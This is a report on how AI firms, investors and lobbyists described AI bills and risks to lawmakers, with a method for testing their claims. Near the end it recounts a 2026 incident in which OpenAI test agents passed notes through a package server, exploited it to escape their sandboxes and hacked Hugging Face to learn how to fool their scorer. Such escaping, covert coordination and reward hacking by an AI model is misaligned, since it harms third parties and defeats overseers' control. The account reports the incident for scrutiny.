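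Developers also wrote to lawmakers directly. Meta predicted that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google predicted that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported. When OpenAI's letter arrived that August, Wiener objected that it didn't criticise any specific provision, but he didn't call anything in it false, according to a summary of his press release on Longterm Wiki.

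He came closer to accusing developers of insincerity a year later, in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said their chief executives had gone to Congress, the White House and Seoul to promise safety testing, and when he tried to put the promise into law, "now they all hate that". This is a complaint about inconsistency, but a company can intend to test its models and still oppose legal penalties for testing them badly. Wiener had called the promises "admirable" but unenforceable in his office's statement on the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

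Wiener also recalled in the podcast that before introducing SB 1047 he sent a draft to various people, and that some of them told him it looked reasonable but later opposed it. This could matter more, because a developer that did so while the text stayed much the same would have held one position in private and another in public. But Wiener wouldn't say who had received the draft, and he amended the bill heavily afterwards.

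He also said that opponents had described a far more sweeping bill than the one he wrote, and that so had some supporters, who read their hopes into it. A legislator who relied on those supporters could have come away with a false belief too.

Wiener's complaints about SB 53 are milder. Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OpenAI and others had concerns, and he called their opposition healthy for a democracy because it showed the legislation was "actually doing something" (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*).

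After the Hugging Face incident, Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech (who wrote a 2026 Illinois law on outside safety audits) asked developers for an independently verified agreement to pace their work until safety research catches up. Their release, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, called the models' behaviour alarming but still didn't accuse OpenAI of misleading anyone.

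### Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes on the RAISE Act

Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, has made the most specific charge against a developer. After both houses passed the bill in 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark posted a list of concerns on X. He wrote that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and thought it had improved, but that some definitions were still too broad and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents was too short. He added that the state could apparently impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies" (quoted in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*).

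Bores replied publicly that a fair amount of this was misleading. He wrote that an "army of lobbyists" was portraying the bill as a burden for startups and that Clark's language "perpetuates that falsehood". The bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing to train models, and financial firms already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The University of Pittsburgh keeps an archive of the posts, including one in which Bores offered to talk to Clark directly.

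This complaint alleges that an exact sentence by a named executive was false, which is rare. Whether it was false depends largely on the word "smaller". A company that spends $100 million on training isn't a startup in the ordinary sense, but it may be tiny compared with Google. One likely example is Safe Superintelligence, a developer with no revenue that is thought to run large training jobs, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Clark's sentence could be true of such a company and still leave most readers picturing a firm of ten people. Bores knew his own bill too well to be misled by the sentence, so the question is whether it misled Governor Hochul, who hadn't yet decided whether to sign the bill.

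Bores and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, soon widened the charge in a joint statement, *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes, 2025). They accused "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of paying for a "disinformation campaign" to "confuse and misinform the public and lawmakers". They explicitly alleged that the industry was misleading legislators, but they named no company and quoted no false statement, so nobody can test the allegation. The statement was prompted by Altman's warning that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming significant, which they welcomed as support for their bill.

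Three weeks later, the sponsors pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for AI. They argued that this showed the "absurdity" of the case against RAISE (Gounardes, 2025, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*). The charge of inconsistency applies only to a company that both signed the code and called similar duties unworkable in New York.

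By October Bores was distinguishing between his opponents among the leading developers and those in venture capital. He told Transformer that he had shown the developers an early draft a year before and a second one that December, and that some had responded with "very substantive engagement". He blamed venture capital groups in California, which he said had declined to suggest changes and then set out to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000, and Google had shown the network's advertisements against the bill more than six million times. The network didn't answer Transformer's questions. Developers were lobbying too, with Alphabet and Meta concentrating their New York spending on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech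 Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

Gounardes told Transformer that he couldn't tell whether opponents of regulation were wilfully ignorant or "more nefarious", and that the consequences were the same. That may be true for a legislator counting votes, but an investigator deciding whether anyone lied has to try to tell the two apart.

The sponsors also complained about pressure from the tech industry. When Hochul scaled down the bill in December 2025, Gounardes warned against caving to "Big Tech and VC bullies", and Bores thought the super PAC Leading the Future wanted to intimidate her as well as him (Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*). The group was attacking Bores in advertisements (Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised Hochul for bringing the bill into line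 with California's law.

### The fight over California's companion bills

AI companions are chatbots that act as a user's friend or partner. In September 2025 California's legislature passed two bills about them, after lawsuits alleged that chatbots had helped young people take their own lives. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companions to children unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to tell users when they were talking to an AI and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide.

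Bauer-Kahan complained to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, that no entity had ever before hired extra lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. Padilla, whose bill lawmakers had weakened, said without complaint that he would have liked the strongest possible protections, but "we live in a democracy" and a bill needs a legislature to pass it and a governor to sign it.

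Most of the visible lobbying came from trade associations and investors. The Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund, and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California in the first half of the year, on these and many other bills. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, reported about $94,000. The American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on political advertisements in California, over two dozen of which attacked AB 1064 and warned that it would "hurt classrooms". The head of the Chamber of Progress argued that almost any AI tool would fit the bill's definition of a companion, a claim an aide could have checked quickly by reading the bill.

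Several trade groups that had opposed both bills came to accept SB 243 after winning concessions, and praised Padilla for working with them. Children's groups withdrew their support because of those concessions. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, criticizing the law rather than any company's statements, warned that the weaker bill could "mislead parents" into thinking their children were safe. The founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction blamed "dirty tricks", but Lima-Strong reports no example from her. Two anonymous sources told him that Padilla's office had consulted Newsom's on the latest amendments. In October Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

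### Advocates and the Encode subpoena

Advocates often know a bill better than the legislators who vote on it, and reporters quote them freely. But they are campaigners, and they can't testify to what a developer told an official in a meeting they didn't attend. The best-known of these advocates is Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that supported SB 53.

Encode had also filed a brief against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, in the lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought. OpenAI responded with subpoenas to Encode and several other nonprofits. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Calvin's home, as Lapowsky recounts in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. It demanded documents about his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate people who supported a bill that would bind it, and denied that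 Musk was funding Encode. (Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which had once received money from Musk and has also funded the publisher of Lapowsky's article.)

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". The company added that its lawyers, not Lehane, were in charge of them. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, so OpenAI had an understandable reason to ask whether Musk was behind it. The demand about SB 53 is harder to explain because the case had nothing to do with that bill, though a link to Musk there might have supported OpenAI's suspicion that he was organising its critics.

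Either way, Calvin's complaint is about pressure on an advocate. This matters to policymakers because they will hear less from the other side if speaking up brings legal bills. Calvin also disputed Lehane's claim, made in a post, that OpenAI "worked to improve SB 53", writing that he laughed out loud when he read it. The amendments OpenAI asked for would show who was right.

Some advocates used to be aides. Landon Klein once worked for the California Assembly's privacy committee, and by 2024 he was at the Future of Life Institute, which backed SB 1047. He told Pluribus News that venture capitalists had mobilised a network of AI companies against the bill and that their motive was largely money. He spoke as a supporter of the bill and described a campaign that anyone could see, so his earlier job adds little weight to his account.

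An advocate's relations with a company can also change quickly. Common Sense Media called OpenAI's proposed child-safety ballot measure a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo", then joined the company in sponsoring a combined measure. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense, said "We said what we said" when Lapowsky asked whether he stood by the earlier accusation. OpenAI said it had acted out of urgency about protecting children.

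### Why aides rarely speak on the record

Aides sit through many of the important briefings, but few have given first-hand accounts under their own names. The people who complained publicly about the lobbying on SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the companion bills were nearly all elected sponsors or advocates. An aide speaks for a lawmaker who may not want a quarrel with a company, and the aide will probably need information from the same lobbyist again.

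Aides may also want to work in the industry. One expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by companies. Another recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Wei and colleagues didn't publish their interviewees' demographics because so few people do this work that readers might have identified them. Many of Lapowsky's sources, who included lawmakers and former OpenAI staff, asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

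Only two of the experts in that study were aides, a current congressional staffer and a former one. The current staffer was among those who complained that companies disclosed too little about how they collected data and what they trained their models on. This complaint is about withholding information, much like Representative Greg Casar's complaints about incomplete answers.

The former staffer described a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials. They gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. The exchange wasn't an AI company, but the example shows why an aide might find it hard to say afterwards whether anyone had misled her. Most of what she heard was true and useful, and nobody told her which parts served the company.

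Some officials had good experiences. A former member of the Biden administration told Lapowsky that Anna Makanju, who led OpenAI's policy work before Lehane, was "a straight shooter" who cared about safety. He hadn't worked with Lehane directly.

Wei and colleagues interviewed policy specialists at think tanks in the EU and Britain, rather than parliamentary aides. The interviewees described companies trying to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold at which stricter rules apply. One pointed out that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. These complaints concern companies' access and influence rather than false statements.

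### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in early 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Besides the two aides, they interviewed academics, think-tank staff, campaigners and grantmakers, and excluded anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Their counts are out of 17 interviews.

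| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Information management: withholding, selecting or falsifying information | 9 |
| The social or technical status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
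| Information overload | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

The nine interviews about information management are limited evidence of deceit, because the category covers honest silence as well as lying, and the experts' examples were mostly of silence. In one example, though, companies had said that they had no information about working conditions at the firms that supply their data. That would be false if they did have it, but the study includes no evidence that they did. The experts were reporting their impressions, and nobody checked a company's statement against its records.

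The counts are also almost three years old and predate the fight over SB 1047. The zero for private threats looks especially dated. In 2025, Bores and Calvin described what they saw as intimidation, and although it was public, an expert asked today would probably mention it.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed public testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours in all. She sorted passages into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it with little interference serve the national interest. She argues that these beliefs made strict regulation seem pointless or even un-American.

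Her best example is a caveat that got lost. Altman told the senators that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal may have come away with an exaggerated belief, but Altman had given him the qualification that would have prevented it.

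Other examples are less convincing as evidence that senators learned these beliefs from the industry. Leach quotes an executive of the chip maker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. The largest figure in her examples, a value of at least $14 quadrillion for AI that matches human abilities, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call to pause the development of more powerful models. Leach also places Yoshua Bengio, an academic who endorsed SB 1047, partly in the technology industry, which further blurs the line between the industry and outside experts.

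Leach regards much of the testimony as hype, but she didn't set out to test whether particular statements were true, and developments in AI have since made some of the speculation look less far-fetched. A transcript also can't show what a witness privately believed. An investigator would need the company's internal records from the time of the hearing to establish that, and neither Leach nor Wei and colleagues had them.

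## Testing claims about a bill or the technology

Anyone can check some claims without a company's internal records, because the text of a bill is public and so is most of the research on how AI models work. Comparing what a lobbyist or investor told officials with the bill or the research is the easiest way to test an accusation. It shows whether a statement was false or misleading, but gives only hints about whether the speaker knew it was.

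For a claim about a bill, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the exact words, the speaker, the audience and the date. Use the original letter, because opponents' summaries tend to sharpen it.
2. Find the version of the bill that was current on that date.
3. Quote the clause, along with any definitions it depends on.
4. Ask whether a fair reader could have understood it that way from the text alone, without the sponsor's assurances about what he meant.
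5. Check whether the speaker repeated the claim after someone corrected it, and whether the correction was right.

SB 1047 is a good bill to practise on because people made so many claims about it and legislators had amended it six times by 5 June 2024. The version that reached the governor differed a great deal from the one Senator Wiener introduced as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024).

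| Version | Models covered | Copies the developer must be able to shut down | Statements to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to May | More than 10^26 computing operations, or similar performance; no dollar figure | All copies and derivatives on machines held by "a person" | Under penalty of perjury |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster, with an exception for some licences | Under penalty of perjury |
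| 20 June | Also models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Under penalty of perjury |
| Passed in August | Fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | Ordinary civil liability for lying |

### Prison for developers

Y Combinator made the most alarming claim in a letter that roughly 140 AI startups also signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The signatories argued that because the bill used a penalty of perjury, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

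The versions of the bill current in June required a company to certify that it was complying, and a false certificate could be perjury. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, as Brookings points out. Since April the bill had also protected a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. A developer that failed to foresee a misuse but was honest about what it had foreseen would not have committed a crime. Y Combinator's claim was therefore false on any fair reading of the bill.

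Other investors were more careful. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece from Andreessen Horowitz, Midha (2024) warned that misrepresenting a model's abilities to the new state agency could lead to jail for perjury. The venture capital trade association NVCA used similar words in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). Both statements were accurate while the bill still included perjury, although it would have helped to add that only a deliberate lie counts.

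After Wiener's correction of 1 July, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" about perjury and moved to a better argument, that company officers would have to swear to estimates nobody knows how to make well, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* makes the same point about the duty to adopt "appropriate" protections against misuse. Leading researchers disagree about which protections are appropriate, so an officer might hesitate to swear that the company has them. This is a fair objection to the drafting. But an honest omission isn't perjury either, so Andreessen Horowitz overstated the objection when it suggested that an officer might face charges for leaving out some dire consequence, however unlikely.

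### A shutdown switch over other people's copies

Critics also claimed that developers would have to be able to shut down copies of their models that other people had downloaded and modified. No developer can do this with an open-source model, so the requirement would have effectively banned releasing large ones.

The critics' reading was fair in the spring. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and it defined a person as any individual, company or other group. Read literally, this covered a modified copy on a stranger's laptop. The California Legislature's text of 16 April still had this wording, so Brookings is wrong that earlier versions "unambiguously required developer control". Wiener wrote more carefully that "we believe" the bill had never covered such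 copies. He may well have intended to exclude them, but the critics could only go by the text.

The California Legislature's version of 5 June narrowed the clause to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models released under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis". The California Chamber of Commerce rightly complained that this was hard to interpret. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) rewrote the definition, and from 20 June a developer had to be able to shut down a derivative, whether a modified or an unmodified copy, only if it controlled it. After that date, the claim about other people's modified copies was false.

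Some opponents persisted. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the "kill switch will devastate the open-source community". Her article didn't mention that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company, according to *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024).

Andreessen Horowitz itself accepted by August that the clause covered only derivatives a developer controlled. It argued instead that the words "a covered model", which had no such limit, still applied to models outside the developer's control. This reading is strained, because any copy someone else had downloaded would count as a derivative. But Brookings calls the wording ambiguous, and legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the final text.

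The bill might still have discouraged open-source releases in other ways. Mozilla (2024), writing with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the goal of responsible development but wanted changes to protect open-source work. Brookings concedes that a jury might have found it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, since people can strip the safeguards from current open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Meta, which releases open models, complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This was a developer's opinion about the bill's burden, which an official could weigh against the bill's text.

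### Startups and the $100 million threshold

Startups had good reason to worry about the early bill, which had no dollar threshold. It covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and because computing gets cheaper, a small company might have reached that level within a few years. Wiener wrote in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that he had added the $100 million test partly to avoid accidentally covering startups.

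Andreessen Horowitz still claimed in its August reply that the bill would cover startups, and gave three reasons. The first was that even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. As evidence, the firm cited startups that had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending nearly that much on one. According to The American Prospect, $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any known model.

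Its second reason was that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The bill did lack a dollar minimum for fine-tuning at that point, and the California Legislature closed this gap in the final text with a minimum of $10 million. But the gap was small, because fine-tuning counted only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million.

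The third reason was wrong. The firm wrote that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. It had focused on the bill's definition of a derivative and missed the definition of a "developer", to whom the main duties applied. A developer was someone who trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one with enough computing power to cross the threshold. If a startup made smaller changes, the original developer remained responsible.

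This false statement is more serious than most of the others, because the firm's chief legal officer made it in a formal letter to Senator Wiener, a month after Wiener had corrected the firm on the same subject. It probably didn't mislead Wiener, who knew his own bill. The letter also included a fairer version of the concern, which was that a startup that builds its product on a large model could lose access if a court ordered the developer to shut the model down.

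### Where the opponents were right

The committee's analysis, written for a hearing on 18 June, called the bill's requirements "not onerous" but conceded several defects. The bill let a developer claim an exemption for a model that lacked dangerous abilities, but the developer had to decide whether the model qualified before training it. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The committee agreed and removed the exemption. (The Chamber went too far in adding that the bill prevented companies from training such models altogether. A company without an exemption could still train a model if it met the other safety duties.)

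The committee also doubted whether a developer could guarantee the safety of its model after someone else had fine-tuned it with almost a third of the original computing power, writing in its analysis, "It is not clear that this is possible". It responded by letting the new state agency revise the threshold starting in 2027.

Some false claims had been true of an earlier version of the bill. The members of Congress who objected in August that the bill forced companies to follow federal guidance were describing an old version. Until June, it had required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", including guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The June amendments changed this to a duty to consider the guidance. Someone who had last read the bill in May could have made this mistake honestly. When a bill changes, critics acting in good faith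 should acknowledge the improvements and explain any remaining objections, as the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) did in a letter to the Assembly's speaker after further changes in August. They still objected to the bill's basic design.

Whether it is true that developers would have to prove their models safe also depends on the date. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that to get the exemption, developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The early text asked them to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous ability, so "guarantee" was an exaggeration, but not a wild one. From 5 June the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty", and "guarantee" became plainly wrong. The polemic *Lies and deception* makes the opposite error in claiming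 that the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'".

Wiener also made a mistake in the letter where he corrected the investors. He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to the committee's summary from two weeks earlier, the attorney general could also act over an imminent threat, and Brookings explains that until the August amendments the attorney general could have sued over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that the bill created new liability, including fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

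The worst misstatements about the bill came from investors. OpenAI is unlikely to have misdescribed a clause in its letter, since Wiener complained that the letter didn't criticise "a single provision of the bill" (PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). Developers belonged to trade groups that fought the bill. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all members of TechNet, for instance. But that doesn't mean they wrote what Y Combinator or Andreessen Horowitz published.

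### The Chamber of Commerce poll

Pollsters can mislead officials about a bill by misdescribing it to voters and then reporting what the voters thought. Between 9 and 12 August 2024, a pollster working for the California Chamber of Commerce asked more than 1,000 Californians about SB 1047. According to the full question, which The American Prospect obtained, the pollster told respondents that "small startup companies" might owe fines of tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". The pollster then mentioned the view that such rules could drive companies and jobs out of the state, and gave no argument for the bill. Of those polled, 46% opposed the bill, 28% supported it and 26% were neutral.

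The Chamber said in its defence that the question came directly from the language of the bill. That is partly true of the fines. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. But only a company that had trained a model that expensive, or fine-tuned one on a very large scale, could owe that much, so the reference to "small startup companies" was false. It is also hard to find the "orders" in the bill, because developers would have written their own safety plans and the attorney general would have had to go to court to impose a penalty.

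The Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes and published the full results only later that day. Officials who saw the percentages without the question could not have known that voters had rejected a different bill, which Wiener called "a made-up bill no one is authoring". There is no sign that the poll changed any votes, and the Assembly passed the actual bill easily.

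Supporters had more favourable polls. One, by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70% support that same month. Its question described safety tests and liability for catastrophes accurately but mentioned no costs or objections. A Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill thought it much fairer than the Chamber's question, and the text of the bill supports that judgement. Even so, an official should ask to see the wording of any poll before relying on the result.

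### The claim that AI is no longer a black box

Claims about technology can't be checked by quoting a clause, as claims about a bill can. The best substitute is to compare them with what specialists had published or said by the date of the claim.

*Lies and deception* reports that Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter in November 2023 claiming that the "black box" nature of AI models had been "resolved". A model is called a black box because its developers can see all the billions of numbers inside it but usually can't tell from them why it gives a particular answer. The claim matters for regulation because, if engineers could read a model's reasoning directly, they could look for dangerous tendencies, and officials would have less need to require elaborate tests.

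The claim was false. The head of the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers, so nobody had resolved the problem in 2023.

It is less clear whether the people behind the letter knew this. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, later retracted the claim, which is consistent with an honest mistake by people who read too much into promising research. But *Lies and deception* reports that he still had it pinned on his Twitter page months afterwards, and that neither he nor the firm answered a request for comment. An investigator should ask whether anyone at the firm wrote to the White House to correct the letter. The claim was material, but there is no evidence that Biden or his staff relied on it.

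### The charge that Anthropic exaggerates the danger

The opposite accusation is that AI developers frighten officials for their own benefit. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a version of it in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 5 October 2026, shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. He accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and asked how he could invite Americans to invest in Anthropic while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). He also complained that the company's warnings left out how AI could defend people against the same threats.

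Moreno quoted Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that it will kill everyone within a decade. These are estimates of different outcomes, so they can differ without contradicting each other. In the passages that Stan reports, Moreno doesn't show that either man believes something other than what he said.

Anthropic says that the danger is real and that it builds AI anyway so as to do it more safely. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, "on far more than I disagree with him". In November a company spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Neither Amodei nor the spokesperson was replying to Moreno, but both were in effect claiming that Anthropic is sincere, and outsiders can partly test that claim.

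A forecast of catastrophe can be insincere, though it can't be false in the way that a description of a bill's clause can. Evidence of insincerity might appear in several places.

One check is the date of the warnings. In May 2023, more than three years before the listing, Amodei signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed it. Amodei therefore didn't invent the warning to sell shares in 2026, though he could have had other commercial reasons for it in 2023.

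Another test is what the company asks of lawmakers. Anthropic asked for a weaker version of SB 1047, under which developers would mostly face penalties after a catastrophe rather than before one. Wiener accepted much of this, and Brookings thinks the change "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. This is good evidence against the theory that Anthropic was stirring up fear to burden smaller rivals with strict regulation. But the request is also awkward for Anthropic, because a company that expects a catastrophe should want the state to step in beforehand. According to Lovely, Anthropic argued that developers needed the freedom to adapt their safety practices as standards evolved. Its co-founder Jack Clark had admitted to Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives are "horrendously warped, including ours".

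Anthropic's account of the danger to Congress can be compared with its account to investors in the prospectus for its listing, the document that describes the company's business and risks. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus. If Anthropic gave investors a much milder account than it gave Congress, at least one of the two audiences would have grounds to complain. If the accounts match, the answer to Moreno's question is that the company is asking people to invest in something it considers dangerous and has told them so.

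Specific claims about danger are easier to test than forecasts. When a developer tells officials that a model broke out of a test environment or could help someone make a weapon, the officials can ask for the test logs and have an outside evaluator repeat the experiment. If the developer exaggerated the result, these checks would show that it made a false statement of fact. For the forecasts, the most damaging evidence would be an internal estimate far below Amodei's public 25% or a private plan to use the warnings to raise the company's value. Moreno could ask Anthropic for both.

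## Testing a company's answers to Congress

When members of Congress send a company numbered questions and it replies in writing, anyone can compare the two. A checker can split each question into its parts, look for each part in the reply and every document it cites, and mark what is missing. The next step is to ask what the company knew and left out. The letters between House Democrats and OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident are a good case to practise on, because OpenAI published a great deal and still left direct questions open.

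### The Hugging Face incident

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It ran them in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many of the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another, but they could reach Artifactory, a shared server that supplied software packages. In May they began leaving notes for one another there, and on 26 May some of them exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI described this in a technical report on 26 August.

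An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a run of ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the Artifactory server, and the next day staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

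By 8 July agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had asked to study the agents' behaviour, counted 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

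In that first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had carried out the attack to find the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and had broken in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In August, OpenAI accepted that most of the agents already had an answer. This looks like an honest error, since the company had called its July findings preliminary.

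### The exchange of letters

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. The letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident and to answer 23 numbered questions by 24 August. The members said they wanted to understand "any potential negligence on the part of OpenAI".

OpenAI almost certainly replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar's follow-up refers to an "August 31st response". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives the date as 2 September, citing Casar's office, but that is the day his office posted the reply online. OpenAI may have been waiting for its technical report, which came out two days after the deadline.

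OpenAI's reply referred the members to a staff talk at the Black Hat security conference, the METR and Redwood study, reports by Hugging Face and JFrog (the maker of Artifactory), and a blog post that linked to the technical report. The reply didn't include the logs. In the follow-up, Casar (2026) called it "insufficient", listed nine points that it had left open, and asked for full answers by 15 September.

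On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again, asking 11 sets of questions with answers due by 13 November. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, after OpenAI dismissed three researchers, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The members were still criticising the reply of 31 August, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't sent a fuller one in September.

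It isn't clear whether OpenAI answered the October letter. The press doesn't seem to have reported a reply, but the company could have answered the members privately. Casar's office posted the August reply, so it is the obvious place to ask.

### Marking the 23 questions

In this table, "answered" would mean that OpenAI's letter answered the question completely. "Referred" means that the letter pointed to a document with an answer that is complete in substance, and "partly" means that the letter or the document dealt with some of the question. "Unanswered" means that neither provided what was asked for. The marks are based on the published documents and on a description of the letter by Casar, who is a critic. If OpenAI gave an answer only in the letter and Casar didn't mention it, the mark should be higher.

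| | What the members asked | Mark | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timeline, in eight parts | Partly | Dates for almost every step, but not what became of the stolen data |
| 2 | Which models took part, and what each did | Referred | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with the role of each |
| 3 | Whether OpenAI uses the same models internally | Partly | A few staff used the research model; nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol |
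| 4 | How often models reached the internet without permission | Unanswered | Some episodes, but no count |
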